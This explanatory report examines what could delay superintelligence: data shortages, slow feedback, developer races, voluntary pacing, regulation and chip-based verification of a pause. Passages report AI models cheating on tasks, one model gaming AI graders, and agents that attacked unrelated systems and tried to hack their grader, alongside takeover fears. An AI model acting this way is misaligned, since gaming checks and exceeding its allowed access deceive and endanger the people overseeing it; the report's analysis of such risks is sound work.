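Cheating rates differ almost eightyfold between models of the same period, which suggests that developers can do a great deal to reduce cheating. The rates of the two Google models differ nearly eightfold, so a company's general approach doesn't determine the rate by itself. However, the models differ in size and ability as well as in training, so the figures don't show which measures worked. They also leave out any cheating that the testers didn't detect, which is why the AI Security Institute treats its own rates as minimums.

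A model that rarely breaks rules may still produce what a grader rewards rather than what the user wanted. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the lowest rate of rule-breaking, as "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly". A test for cheating would not count this behavior because it breaks no rule.

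Even a very low cheating rate can spoil training on the hardest tasks. Suppose a model cheats in 0.8 per cent of its attempts and is rewarded every time. On tasks that it solves honestly half the time, 1.6 per cent of its rewards come from cheating, but on tasks that it solves honestly 1 per cent of the time, 44 per cent do. Small flaws in scoring therefore do the most damage on problems that models rarely solve, and developers who want superhuman ability have to train models on such problems.

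### Three kinds of missing data

Davidson's Forethought article is the most thorough argument that a shortage of data will not stop rapid progress. He asks how such a shortage would affect a software intelligence explosion, and separates three things that developers might lack:

- **Quantity** means more data of a kind they already have, such as more web pages or more programming exercises of the same difficulty.
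- **Quality** means better examples of the same skills, such as an expert's careful solution to a hard problem in place of a student's attempt.
- **Coverage** means examples of skills that are absent from the data, such as operating the machines in a particular factory.

Davidson does not expect the quantity of data to matter much during an intelligence explosion. Better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute and less data, and researchers can use the same data in every experiment.

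Data quality is a bigger worry. Until now, developers have improved their data by filtering out bad text, hiring better experts and turning existing software into exercises. These methods all draw on skill that people already have, and they stop working at what Davidson calls the human-quality ceiling. Above it, AI systems have to make better examples than any that exist. A model can think about a problem for a long time, and developers can then train the next model to produce the result immediately, but this takes compute that they could have used for something else.

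He also expects a problem, which he calls the paradigm tax, whenever AI systems invent something new. Today's models understand the transformer, their own network design, because people have written millions of explanations, discussions and programs about it. If an AI system invented a replacement, no such body of writing would exist. The system's own write-up would not be enough, because current models need many varied examples to learn a concept well. A system that matched human researchers on today's methods could therefore fall behind them again on the methods it had just invented. The developers would have to generate the missing material artificially or find a way for models to learn from fewer examples.

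### Would progress still accelerate?

Davidson argues that these difficulties slow every advance, but that each advance can still take less time than the one before, because going beyond human examples makes them all harder by roughly the same proportion.

The argument is sound if the proportion is constant. Suppose that the first of five successive improvements would take 6 months, and each later one 20 per cent less time than the one before. In the second row below, missing data makes every step 50 per cent longer. In the third, the multiplier also starts at 1.5 but grows by 30 per cent with each step.

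| Penalty for missing data | Months for each of five steps | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0, 4.8, 3.8, 3.1, 2.5 | 20 months |
| Constant | 9.0, 7.2, 5.8, 4.6, 3.7 | 30 months |
| Growing | 9.0, 9.4, 9.7, 10.1, 10.5 | 49 months |

If the penalty is constant, progress starts later but still accelerates, whereas a growing penalty makes each step take longer than the last, so there is no intelligence explosion.

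Davidson has some reasons to expect a constant penalty. Every new method, whether the first or the fifth, starts without a library of examples, and the penalty disappears once developers find a way to learn from only a few. He also points out that data in many areas is already close to the limit of human ability. If progress in those areas has not slowed, the penalty there must be small. The mathematical results of 2026 fit this view, since models kept improving after they had gone past the problems that people had solved.

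Davidson's case for superhuman data rests on the claim that setting a hard problem and verifying the answer is easier than solving it. This is true of mathematics, where answers can be checked easily and reliably, and of much of programming, but it is doubtful for judgement and research taste. The AI judge's error on freelance work grew from nothing to more than twofold as the models it was judging improved. If developers build a better judge from each new model, the error might stay constant. If judges fall further behind the models they judge with each generation, it will grow.

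Davidson thinks that a large fraction of the measured gains attributed to better algorithms may have come from better data. If half of those gains came from human expertise and nothing replaced it, the parameter r would also halve, for example from 1.6 to 0.8. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1. If developers could replace the expertise at a fixed extra cost, r would stay the same.

Davidson would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the length of a software intelligence explosion.

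### The case for a longer delay

Two people interviewed by Transformer expect more trouble. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, argues that AI research consists of many skills that people learn only through experience, such as running a huge cluster of chips or coordinating dozens of research projects. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some of it depends on studies that nobody has done, so even a more efficient learner would lack the data it needs.

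Reed imagines every employee at the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and explaining their work aloud. He predicts that developers would need months of recordings before they could begin, that their first attempt would fail, and that they would have to work out how to use a new kind of data. He expects such delays to stretch the transition by several years.

Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice environments for several leading AI developers. He says the work depends heavily on scarce experts. To train a model to resist hidden malicious instructions, for example, his company needs top specialists in attacking AI systems, and there are few to hire. He warns that developers who move too fast will "just produce slop". McIntyre's business benefits if such expertise stays valuable, but he sees more directly than Davidson or Reed how developers make this data.

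Davidson and Reed agree more than their conclusions suggest. Davidson is optimistic about what happens after AI research is automated, but he accepts that a lack of data might significantly delay that automation. Models have plenty of examples of code but few of good research judgement, and what they learn from reinforcement learning still transfers poorly to new situations.

Davidson's argument depends on the difference between a trained model and the method that trained it. AlphaZero's learning method mastered both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. Davidson expects AI researchers to discover a method that learns from as few examples as a person does, and to develop it on digital tasks before applying it elsewhere. If a thousand people in each occupation then recorded their work for four months, the system would have over 300 years of experience of each job.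 Companies might refuse to share recordings with a developer that also serves their competitors, but Davidson thinks the developer could agree to use each company's recordings only for that company.

Reed doubts that automated researchers would be good at finding a new learning method, the step on which everything else depends. Nobody has tested this directly. AI has made some progress in transferring abilities from digital tasks to physical ones. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent on a test with a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6 per cent for Fable 5.1, and did better even on tasks for which Anthropic had not explicitly trained it. A simulated robot doesn't have to deal with worn parts or slippery floors, so the result only partly answers the sceptics.

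### Feedback that nobody can hurry

Some data takes a long time to collect no matter how many experts or chips a developer has. Genewein and colleagues give the examples of slow chemical reactions, heavy objects that take time to move, and new organisms and complex weather systems, which nobody can simulate precisely over long periods. Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, argues in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (The Korea Times) that AI is therefore most powerful where feedback is fast and clear. A cancer treatment has to work in living bodies that take years to respond, and intelligence may help researchers choose better experiments without shortening them.

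Suppose a research programme needs six rounds, each with three months of thinking and nine months of experiment, for a total of six years. If AI cut the thinking time to zero, the programme would still take four and a half years. If AI also chose better experiments, so that only three rounds were needed, it would take a little over two. In this example, choosing better experiments saves more time than thinking faster.

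Manufacturing has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Mukunda cites a calculation by the historian Alex Wellerstein that Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for only 4 per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost, while the plants that made uranium and plutonium accounted for 80 per cent. These figures don't measure how long each part took, but even the cleverest physicists couldn't have built a bomb without the plants.

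Slow feedback delays superintelligence less than it delays cures and factories. DeepMind's definition compares a system with large groups of experts, who also have to wait for cells to grow. A system could outperform them by choosing better experiments, without running any of them faster. Slow feedback delays superintelligence mainly if a system can learn to choose well only by seeing the results of many experiments, or if further progress needs better chips, which come from real factories. Kapoor and colleagues add that clinical trials take years partly because of regulation, and they want researchers to ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing.

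### Ways round the shortage

Self-play needs neither demonstrations nor judges. Two copies of a system play against each other, the rules determine the winner, and both improve at the same rate. AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours this way. The method requires a contest with a clear winner, so it suits games and perhaps computer security, where one system attacks and another defends. In a contest of arguments, a human or AI judge would have to pick the winner, and the systems might learn to be persuasive rather than right.

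Other problems are much easier to check than to solve. It takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can check in seconds that 83 and 97 do. One AI system can therefore set problems for another by choosing the answer first, and make them harder as the second one improves. Genewein and colleagues call this a setter-solver loop. The solver can go far beyond human ability, but only on problems of the kind that the setter can produce, and a series of such problems may gradually stop being useful.

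AI systems could also write the tests for work that has no simple answer, but so far METR's staff have found none of the tests that models designed for them useful. An AI critic did improve the work on the freelance projects, which suggests that a flawed judge can still help if another judge has the final word. Paul Christiano proposed building a better judge through iterated amplification, which divides a hard question into parts that a weaker system can handle and then trains a stronger system on the combined answers. This works only if the question can be divided, which may be hardest for problems that need a new idea.

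Genewein and colleagues also suggest scoring AI systems on open-ended goals such as general scientific progress. Real-world results would determine the scores, and no system could reach the top of the scale. But the results would come rarely and late, so training would be slow and noisy.

Simulation speeds up the feedback because a developer can run a virtual robot or a virtual company millions of times at once, and the system learns from every run. But it can learn only what the simulation gets right, and a strong learner will also find and exploit the simulation's errors. Predictions of real objects can replace some experiments. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 accurately modelled the structure of 28 out of 34 capsids, the protein shells that can carry gene therapies into the body, according to the Hindustan Times report. Biologists could use such predictions to make and test fewer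 shells, but they would still need real measurements to find the six that the model got wrong.

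## Do developers need to cooperate, and could they agree to slow down?

Superintelligence could be too large a project for any one company, in which case it would have to wait until several pool their data, chips and ideas. Even if companies can build it on their own, building it safely would take an agreement to slow down, because each has reason to cut corners while it fears that the others will get there first.

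### Can one company build it alone?

Several companies have reached similar levels of ability without a joint project. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. For example, OpenAI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis only weeks before Anthropic's Claude helped to prove the full version.

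The companies are not wholly independent, since they buy chips from the same few suppliers and all build on the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Their record shows that they don't need to merge, though they may need each other's published work. The field may be narrowing. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI now dominate and that other companies will struggle to catch up. A narrower field would not by itself delay superintelligence, which needs only one successful developer.

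If effective compute grows tenfold a year, pooling chips would save developers only months. Two equal developers that combined their chips would gain less than four months, and five would gain a little over eight. If chip supply stopped growing and only algorithms improved, by threefold a year, five developers would save about a year and a half.

Secrecy also slows progress, because each company repeats experiments that its rivals have already run, though the companies don't publish enough for outsiders to know how many. If two companies of equal size shared every finding, never repeated an experiment, and so improved their algorithms ninefold a year instead of threefold, a thousandfold increase in effective compute would take about two years instead of 2.9. This estimate of the benefit is generous because it assumes that no findings spread between companies today, when in fact employees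 change jobs, researchers publish, and companies study each other's products.

Some of the duplication is also useful, because a second laboratory can catch a result that came from a lucky run and separate teams try different ideas. Like bad measurement, secrecy would add a new delay only if it got worse.

### Why slowing down may take an agreement

In September 2026, Amodei argued for a slower pace of AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. One reason was that AI was helping to build its successors and, since about the summer, had been advancing drastically faster. He was also alarmed by an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and had tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group with similar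 faults could take over much of the internet.

Amodei had not supported earlier calls for a pause. He wrote that developers could have done little with extra time in 2023, because models were too weak to show the dangerous behaviour that safety researchers needed to study. Current models do show it, and he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to work on safety.

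In July, 1,224 employees of the leading companies signed an open letter, which thezvi reproduces in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools for a slowdown, but did not call for an immediate one.

A small example from game theory shows why a developer might race even if it would prefer that everybody slowed down. Two developers each decide whether to hold back or race, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers show how good each outcome is for the developer making the choice:

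| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

Both developers do best if both hold back. But a developer that holds back alone gets nothing, so its choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to hold back. If that probability is p, the average results are:

holding back = 4 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 4p

racing = 3 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 2p

Holding back is at least as good as racing when 4p is at least 1 + 2p, which means p is at least 50 per cent. At 40 per cent, racing gives 1.8 and holding back gives 1.6. At 60 per cent, racing gives 2.2 and holding back gives 2.4. Two developers who want the same thing can therefore end up racing only because each doubts the other.

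The problem changes if the prize for racing alone rises from 3 to 5. If p is the chance that the other developer holds back, racing then gives 1 + 4p on average, always one more than holding back. Each developer races even if it is certain that the other will hold back, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 4. Trust cannot solve this version, but a penalty can if it takes more than 1, on average, from a developer that races. If inspectors catch only half of those who break the agreement, the penalty has to be more than 2.

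The number of developers also matters. Suppose a company has five rivals, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of holding back. The chance that all five hold back is only 33 per cent. If one racer is enough to spoil the result, the company should race.

People disagree about which version of the table describes AI. When Donald Trump announced a safety accord with AI companies in September, he said there would be "a winner and a loser", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. On that view, racing alone is worth 5 or more. The employees who signed the letter wrote as if the main obstacle were the lack of tools for slowing down together, which is closer to the version with a 3. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI has complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether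 its rivals follow comparable standards, which in the table's terms means it doesn't know p.

Amodei, who calls his strategy a "race to the top", also argues that holding back alone is worth more than 0. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Those companies then often became more interested in those practices. If such benefits raised the 0 in the table to 1, holding back would be at least as good as racing, whatever the other developer did. But recruits and reputation may not be worth that much to a company in a close race.

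The table leaves out time. Real developers choose again every few months and can respond to their rivals' earlier choices, which makes cooperation easier as long as they can see whether their rivals are cooperating.

### What companies have agreed and done

Alberto reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman, xAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis expressed support for Amodei's September proposal, and Altman promised to follow Anthropic in letting independent evaluators work inside OpenAI. OpenAI also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models that month to work on safety and security, at what it called a "real competitive cost".

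The main joint commitment was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of these measures. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

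The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. None of the commitments obliges a company to slow down, but they might make a later slowdown easier, because outside auditors would have to confirm that rivals were keeping to it.

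On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety work was not going well enough. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security, and more than a hundred other employees were following them. It also began a policy of waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt.

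OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours later. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that developers should limit how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and raise the limit as safety methods and human abilities improve. They would define the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But they did not say what the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

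A developer could make a model much more capable without approaching a limit on perplexity, as the Claude Sonnet results showed. Pachocki has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning.

### How much the voluntary measures delay

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, estimated the effect of Anthropic's measures on 1 December. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

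The effect is so small because Anthropic postponed a training run but let research continue. Its staff can still run smaller experiments, and the postponed run will include whatever they discover in the meantime. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan found that algorithmic progress has recently improved models more than larger training runs have, so most of the work that improves models continues. Amodei accepts that this research will make up for part of the delay, but by no means all of it. He may be thinking of when the next model is released, while Lifland's figure is for when dangerous abilities arrive some generations later. Lifland also thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the delay.

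The 14-day waiting period does more, because it affects the tools that researchers use. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the same measure into the AI Futures Project's model and calculated the delay to superintelligence. They also tested the longer wait that Amodei wants Congress to require of every leading developer:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
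|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

During a wait, researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If a new model would make them 20 per cent faster, 14 days of work with the old model would take 11.7 days with the new one, so a 14-day wait loses them a little over two days. Later models then arrive late as well, and the losses add up. The losses also grow as AI does more of the research, because each new model then makes a bigger difference. As a result, researchers can lose 126 days from a 60-day wait.

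These estimates are medians of very wide ranges. They all come from one forecasting model, so Lifland's agreement with Gould and Bostock is not independent confirmation. The estimates assume that developers apply the wait to every improvement from the start of 2027, which Lifland calls generous. Even on that assumption, the longer wait would gain about four months of the extra year or two Amodei hopes for.

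Critics say the measures are too weak or largely publicity. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei proposes slowing to 85 when he ought to stop. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* treats the announcement largely as publicity. Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in a 26 October filing, before its shares began trading, and its new products appeared on schedule. Nobody outside the company can confirm the original or new date of the training run.

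The complaint about checking is the more useful one, because an agreement among rivals can't work unless each can see what the others are doing. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes a way to check that a developer observes a waiting period. The developer gives an auditor a hash of each new version of a model. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the model's exact parameters, so the auditor can recognise the model later without holding a copy. For a fixed number of days, the developer may then use that version only for safety testing. The auditor can release one named version early in a serious emergency, such as a harmful model already doing damage.

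An auditor would still need to see which models a company's researchers were using each day. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, but in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi finds that neither has fully delivered it, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. Secrecy therefore hinders an agreement to slow down more than it slows the research itself.

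### Delayed release and delayed development

Governments have delayed the release of some models, which is different from delaying their development. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes a June executive order that set up a voluntary framework giving the US government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. A company can hand over a model while it is still preparing the launch, so the release may not be delayed even if the government takes the full 30 days.

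On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's article calls the result a licensing system in practice.

A company loses sales and customers during such delays, but its researchers can usually keep working with a model that the public can't buy. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and, according to Amodei, probably lost a good part of a lead of several months. But METR found that the company's models had been improving almost twice as fast since October 2025, a period that includes both the wait for Mythos and the June withdrawal. A release delay would slow development only if the company lost so much revenue that it bought fewer chips, and 19 days is far too short for that.

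State laws impose even less delay. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and shortens the reporting time to 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time and adds yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). None of these laws requires a waiting period before training or release. They will probably have almost no effect on when superintelligence arrives, although the published frameworks and incident reports would give later regulators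 useful information.

Congress could do more by delaying development itself. Amodei's plan would let the government block the training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2* describes a bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would create an emergency power to shut systems down. The bill would also permanently stop states from enforcing their own rules in the area, so nobody else could act if the responsible federal official chose not to.

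Federal AI legislation has largely stalled, but Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Their leaders want a bill, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Trump could veto it. The AI Futures Project argues that the US government could already make American companies slow down, and that setting up the rules would take little time. If so, the main obstacle is a lack of political will.

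### What Washington and Beijing want

Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". In November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026).

The Chinese reaction was also hostile. Alberto reports that Xi Jinping dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook" and that the state newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep Washington in control of the technology. Amodei had given them some reason to think so, since the same essays argue for keeping advanced chips out of China.

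The two governments have cooperated a little. In September they agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei praised. China's foreign minister said Beijing was speeding up its plans for a global organisation for AI cooperation, according to Semafor's *View*. A hotline won't slow anybody's research, but hearing about a rival's accidents may give a country more reason to believe that the rival wants to avoid them.

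### Proposals for an international halt

The AI Futures Project wants much more than a waiting period. Lifland argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, and that the United States' lead over China is far too short to allow that. He wants American developers to pause research on more capable AI as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. The United States would then negotiate an agreement with China. If China refused, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead.

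*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July, sets out the project's preferred agreement, which would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Semafor describes a joint American and Chinese pause in the most advanced research, lasting a couple of years, with elaborate measures against cheating. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2028, the agreement would delay it by twelve years, longer than most of the technical obstacles are likely to.

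The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ level most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under. Owners of more than about 16 H100 chips would have to move them to registered sites where inspectors could monitor them. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer.

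### Checking compliance through chips

Because inspectors can't count ideas, they would have to check an agreement to slow down by counting chips. A handful of companies make all the advanced chips, so factories could report every AI chip they sell, and buyers could register where they keep it. Inspectors would visit the registered sites and use satellite images and electricity records to look for undeclared ones. They would also have to find the millions of chips already sold. Amodei supports a bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, that would make exported chips report their location, which would also help inspectors.

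Checking what the chips are doing is harder, because a data centre that serves customers looks much like one that trains a new model. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that each chip occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it is working on. The developer would give inspectors a record of its declared training runs, and the inspectors would rerun a few short stretches to check that the fingerprints match. A fingerprint that matched no declared run would suggest that the developer had hidden a run.

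No system would find every chip, so the practical aim is to make cheating slow enough for other countries to notice and respond. *AI breakout time: a mechanism for an enforceable AI pause* takes this idea from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having a bomb. For AI, breakout time is how long a cheating country would need to pass the agreed limit.

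To have a year's warning before anybody could train a model with 10²⁶ operations, inspectors would have to be confident that no country had hidden more than about 8,000 H100 chips. This is a rough estimate. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in a real training run, so about 8,000 of them could finish the run in a year. That is less than 1 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2. The chips would need only about 16 megawatts, and a site of that size is far easier to hide than a uranium enrichment plant.

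The limit would also tighten every year. If algorithms improved threefold a year in secret, after two years the hidden site could get the same result with a ninth of the chips, or about 900. Those chips would draw less than 2 megawatts, and inspectors would have to find a single ordinary-sized building.

Research on algorithms is hardest to detect. Developing FlashAttention took less computing than a single H100 can do in three weeks. Counting chips would not be enough to stop dangerous research, so MIRI's draft treaty relies on laws and several other ways of checking. But many of the best methods show their full value only in large training runs, which inspectors can find, so a country could collect promising ideas in secret but might not know which of them worked.

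The Iran nuclear deal also shows how long an agreement can take. Negotiators needed about 20 months to get from an interim deal in 2013 to the final one in 2015, and the United States left it in 2018. Long negotiations would delay superintelligence only if developers paused their work to wait for the result. Otherwise, superintelligence might arrive before the agreement that was supposed to make it safe.

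### The case against slowing

Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, mainly because an authoritarian state might build advanced AI first. His figures leave little room for a slowdown by the US alone. If China is 12 months behind and keeps its pace, American developers can delay their progress by at most 12 months in total before China catches up, whether they stop completely for a year or work at half speed for two. A six-month lead would allow at most six months of delay.

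Export controls could extend that lead by slowing China down, and thezvi thinks the lead is already longer than Amodei believes. He adds that a Chinese company that caught up might not push the frontier much further. This second claim is more doubtful, and a slowdown that depends on it would be a large gamble.

A halt might also lose much of its effect when it ended. Suppose governments banned large training runs for two years but allowed chip production and small experiments. If chips and algorithms kept improving at the rates Genewein and colleagues assume, developers would have over a hundred times as much effective compute by the end. They could then quickly make up most of the lost progress, leaving safety researchers less time to study each new generation. A lasting delay would also need limits on chips and research, which would make an agreement harder to reach. Supporters answer that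 governments should lift a halt only when researchers know how to build such systems safely, not on a fixed date.

Others object that nobody can define what should slow down. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers "pacing" to "pause" as a goal. A limit based on capability would need measurements that METR and other testers can't yet make reliably. Lifland therefore prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which is easier to measure. A compute cap would allow faster progress than planned if algorithms improved quickly, but inspectors could tell whether a company had kept to it.

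Enforcing a halt would also give some authority great power over a valuable technology, and governments might use that power for other purposes. Supporters of a halt point out that states already control nuclear material without becoming totalitarian. The comparison weakens as fewer chips are needed to build the technology, because inspectors would then have to watch many more people.

The most serious drawback of a slowdown is that people would wait longer for AI's benefits. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If more advanced AI would have prevented even 1 per cent of those deaths, an 18-month delay would lead to 900,000 more deaths. But more than eight billion people are alive, so a slowdown that reduced the chance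 of human extinction by just over a hundredth of a percentage point would save as many lives on average.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about the size of the risk and whether more time would reduce it. thezvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until safety and security are much better. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible, or that a pause would hand the lead to a less careful developer, will consider only the 900,000 lives.

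A halt also wouldn't necessarily stop most of the benefits. Semafor's article argues that current systems alone could support years of innovation and growth if companies built enough data centres to run them. The argument is more convincing for office work and software than for medicine, where the hardest problems may need better systems.

In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, take all these costs seriously but still want governments to prepare. They recommend measures that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. Inspection methods take years to develop, so a government that began work on them only after deciding to slow down would have no way to check an agreement when it needed one.

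## How much delay do the obstacles add up to?

Estimates of the delay from a single obstacle range from two or three days, for Anthropic's postponed training run, to about twelve years, for a joint American and Chinese slowdown until 2040. Adding up these estimates would give the wrong total, because several obstacles may delay developers at the same time, and overcoming one can make another easier or harder to overcome. Some forecasters estimate the chance of overcoming each obstacle by a certain date, then multiply those chances together. Others ask which obstacle limits progress at each stage, and for how long.

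### Multiplying the chances

Sanders and Allyn-Feuer (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, listed ten things that would all have to happen by 2043. They estimated the chance of each, assuming that the ones before it had happened:

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| Researchers find a way for AGI to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 for an hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
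| Companies invent good, cheap robots and build them in large numbers | 60% |
| Industry massively expands the production of chips and power | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a derailing delay | 90% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

Multiplying the odds of the individual steps gives 0.4 per cent. Sanders and Allyn-Feuer thought that getting above 10 per cent would require unreasonably high odds on those steps.

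They used an unusual definition of "transformative AGI", AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, so their list includes robots and a price per hour. A superintelligence could meet DeepMind's definition without a body and at enormous expense. Removing the steps for cost, robots and mass production of chips raises their estimate more than 20-fold, to 9 per cent. That is a little too high, since a superintelligence would still need a great many chips.

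The software steps look better now than they did in 2023. Since then, Claude has helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, and AI agents have learned to carry out long programming tasks. The 60 per cent for the algorithms therefore seems low, although models still lack continual learning.

The record on learning speed is more mixed. Sanders and Allyn-Feuer pointed to self-driving cars, which were learning more slowly than teenagers despite huge investment, because simulations were imperfect and real practice was expensive. Cars still need far more practice than a teenager, but a fleet can collect it in parallel. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports that Waymo's cars give more than half a million rides a week. The company's analysis found that they have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. California still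 barred them from freeways in November, after several drove into a construction closure.

Even if both software steps were certain, the product would rise only to 1.7 per cent, mainly because of the 16 per cent probability for cost. Sanders and Allyn-Feuer thought that software and hardware together would have to become about 100,000 times as cost-efficient. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability has been falling about tenfold a year. At that rate a 100,000-fold gain would take five years, and at fourfold a year it would take a little over eight, so both would end well before 2043. But these rates describe abilities that models already have, and the first AGI may be much more expensive to run than today's models.

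### Steps that stand or fall together

Multiplying the chances of each step is most likely to give a wrong answer when the steps depend on one another. Suppose there are five steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of success. If they are independent, the chance of clearing all five is 17 per cent. If they all depend on the same thing, such as whether AI becomes good at research, they succeed or fail together and the chance is 70 per cent. Most real cases lie in between. If success at the first step raised the odds of the later ones to 85, 90, 95 and 95 per cent, the chance of clearing all five would be 48 per cent.

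Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple stage fallacy. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave each about a 50 per cent chance, and multiplied them to get a 2 per cent chance of winning. If Trump survived the first few stages, he would be a much stronger candidate than Silver had assumed, so Silver should have given the later stages higher probabilities.

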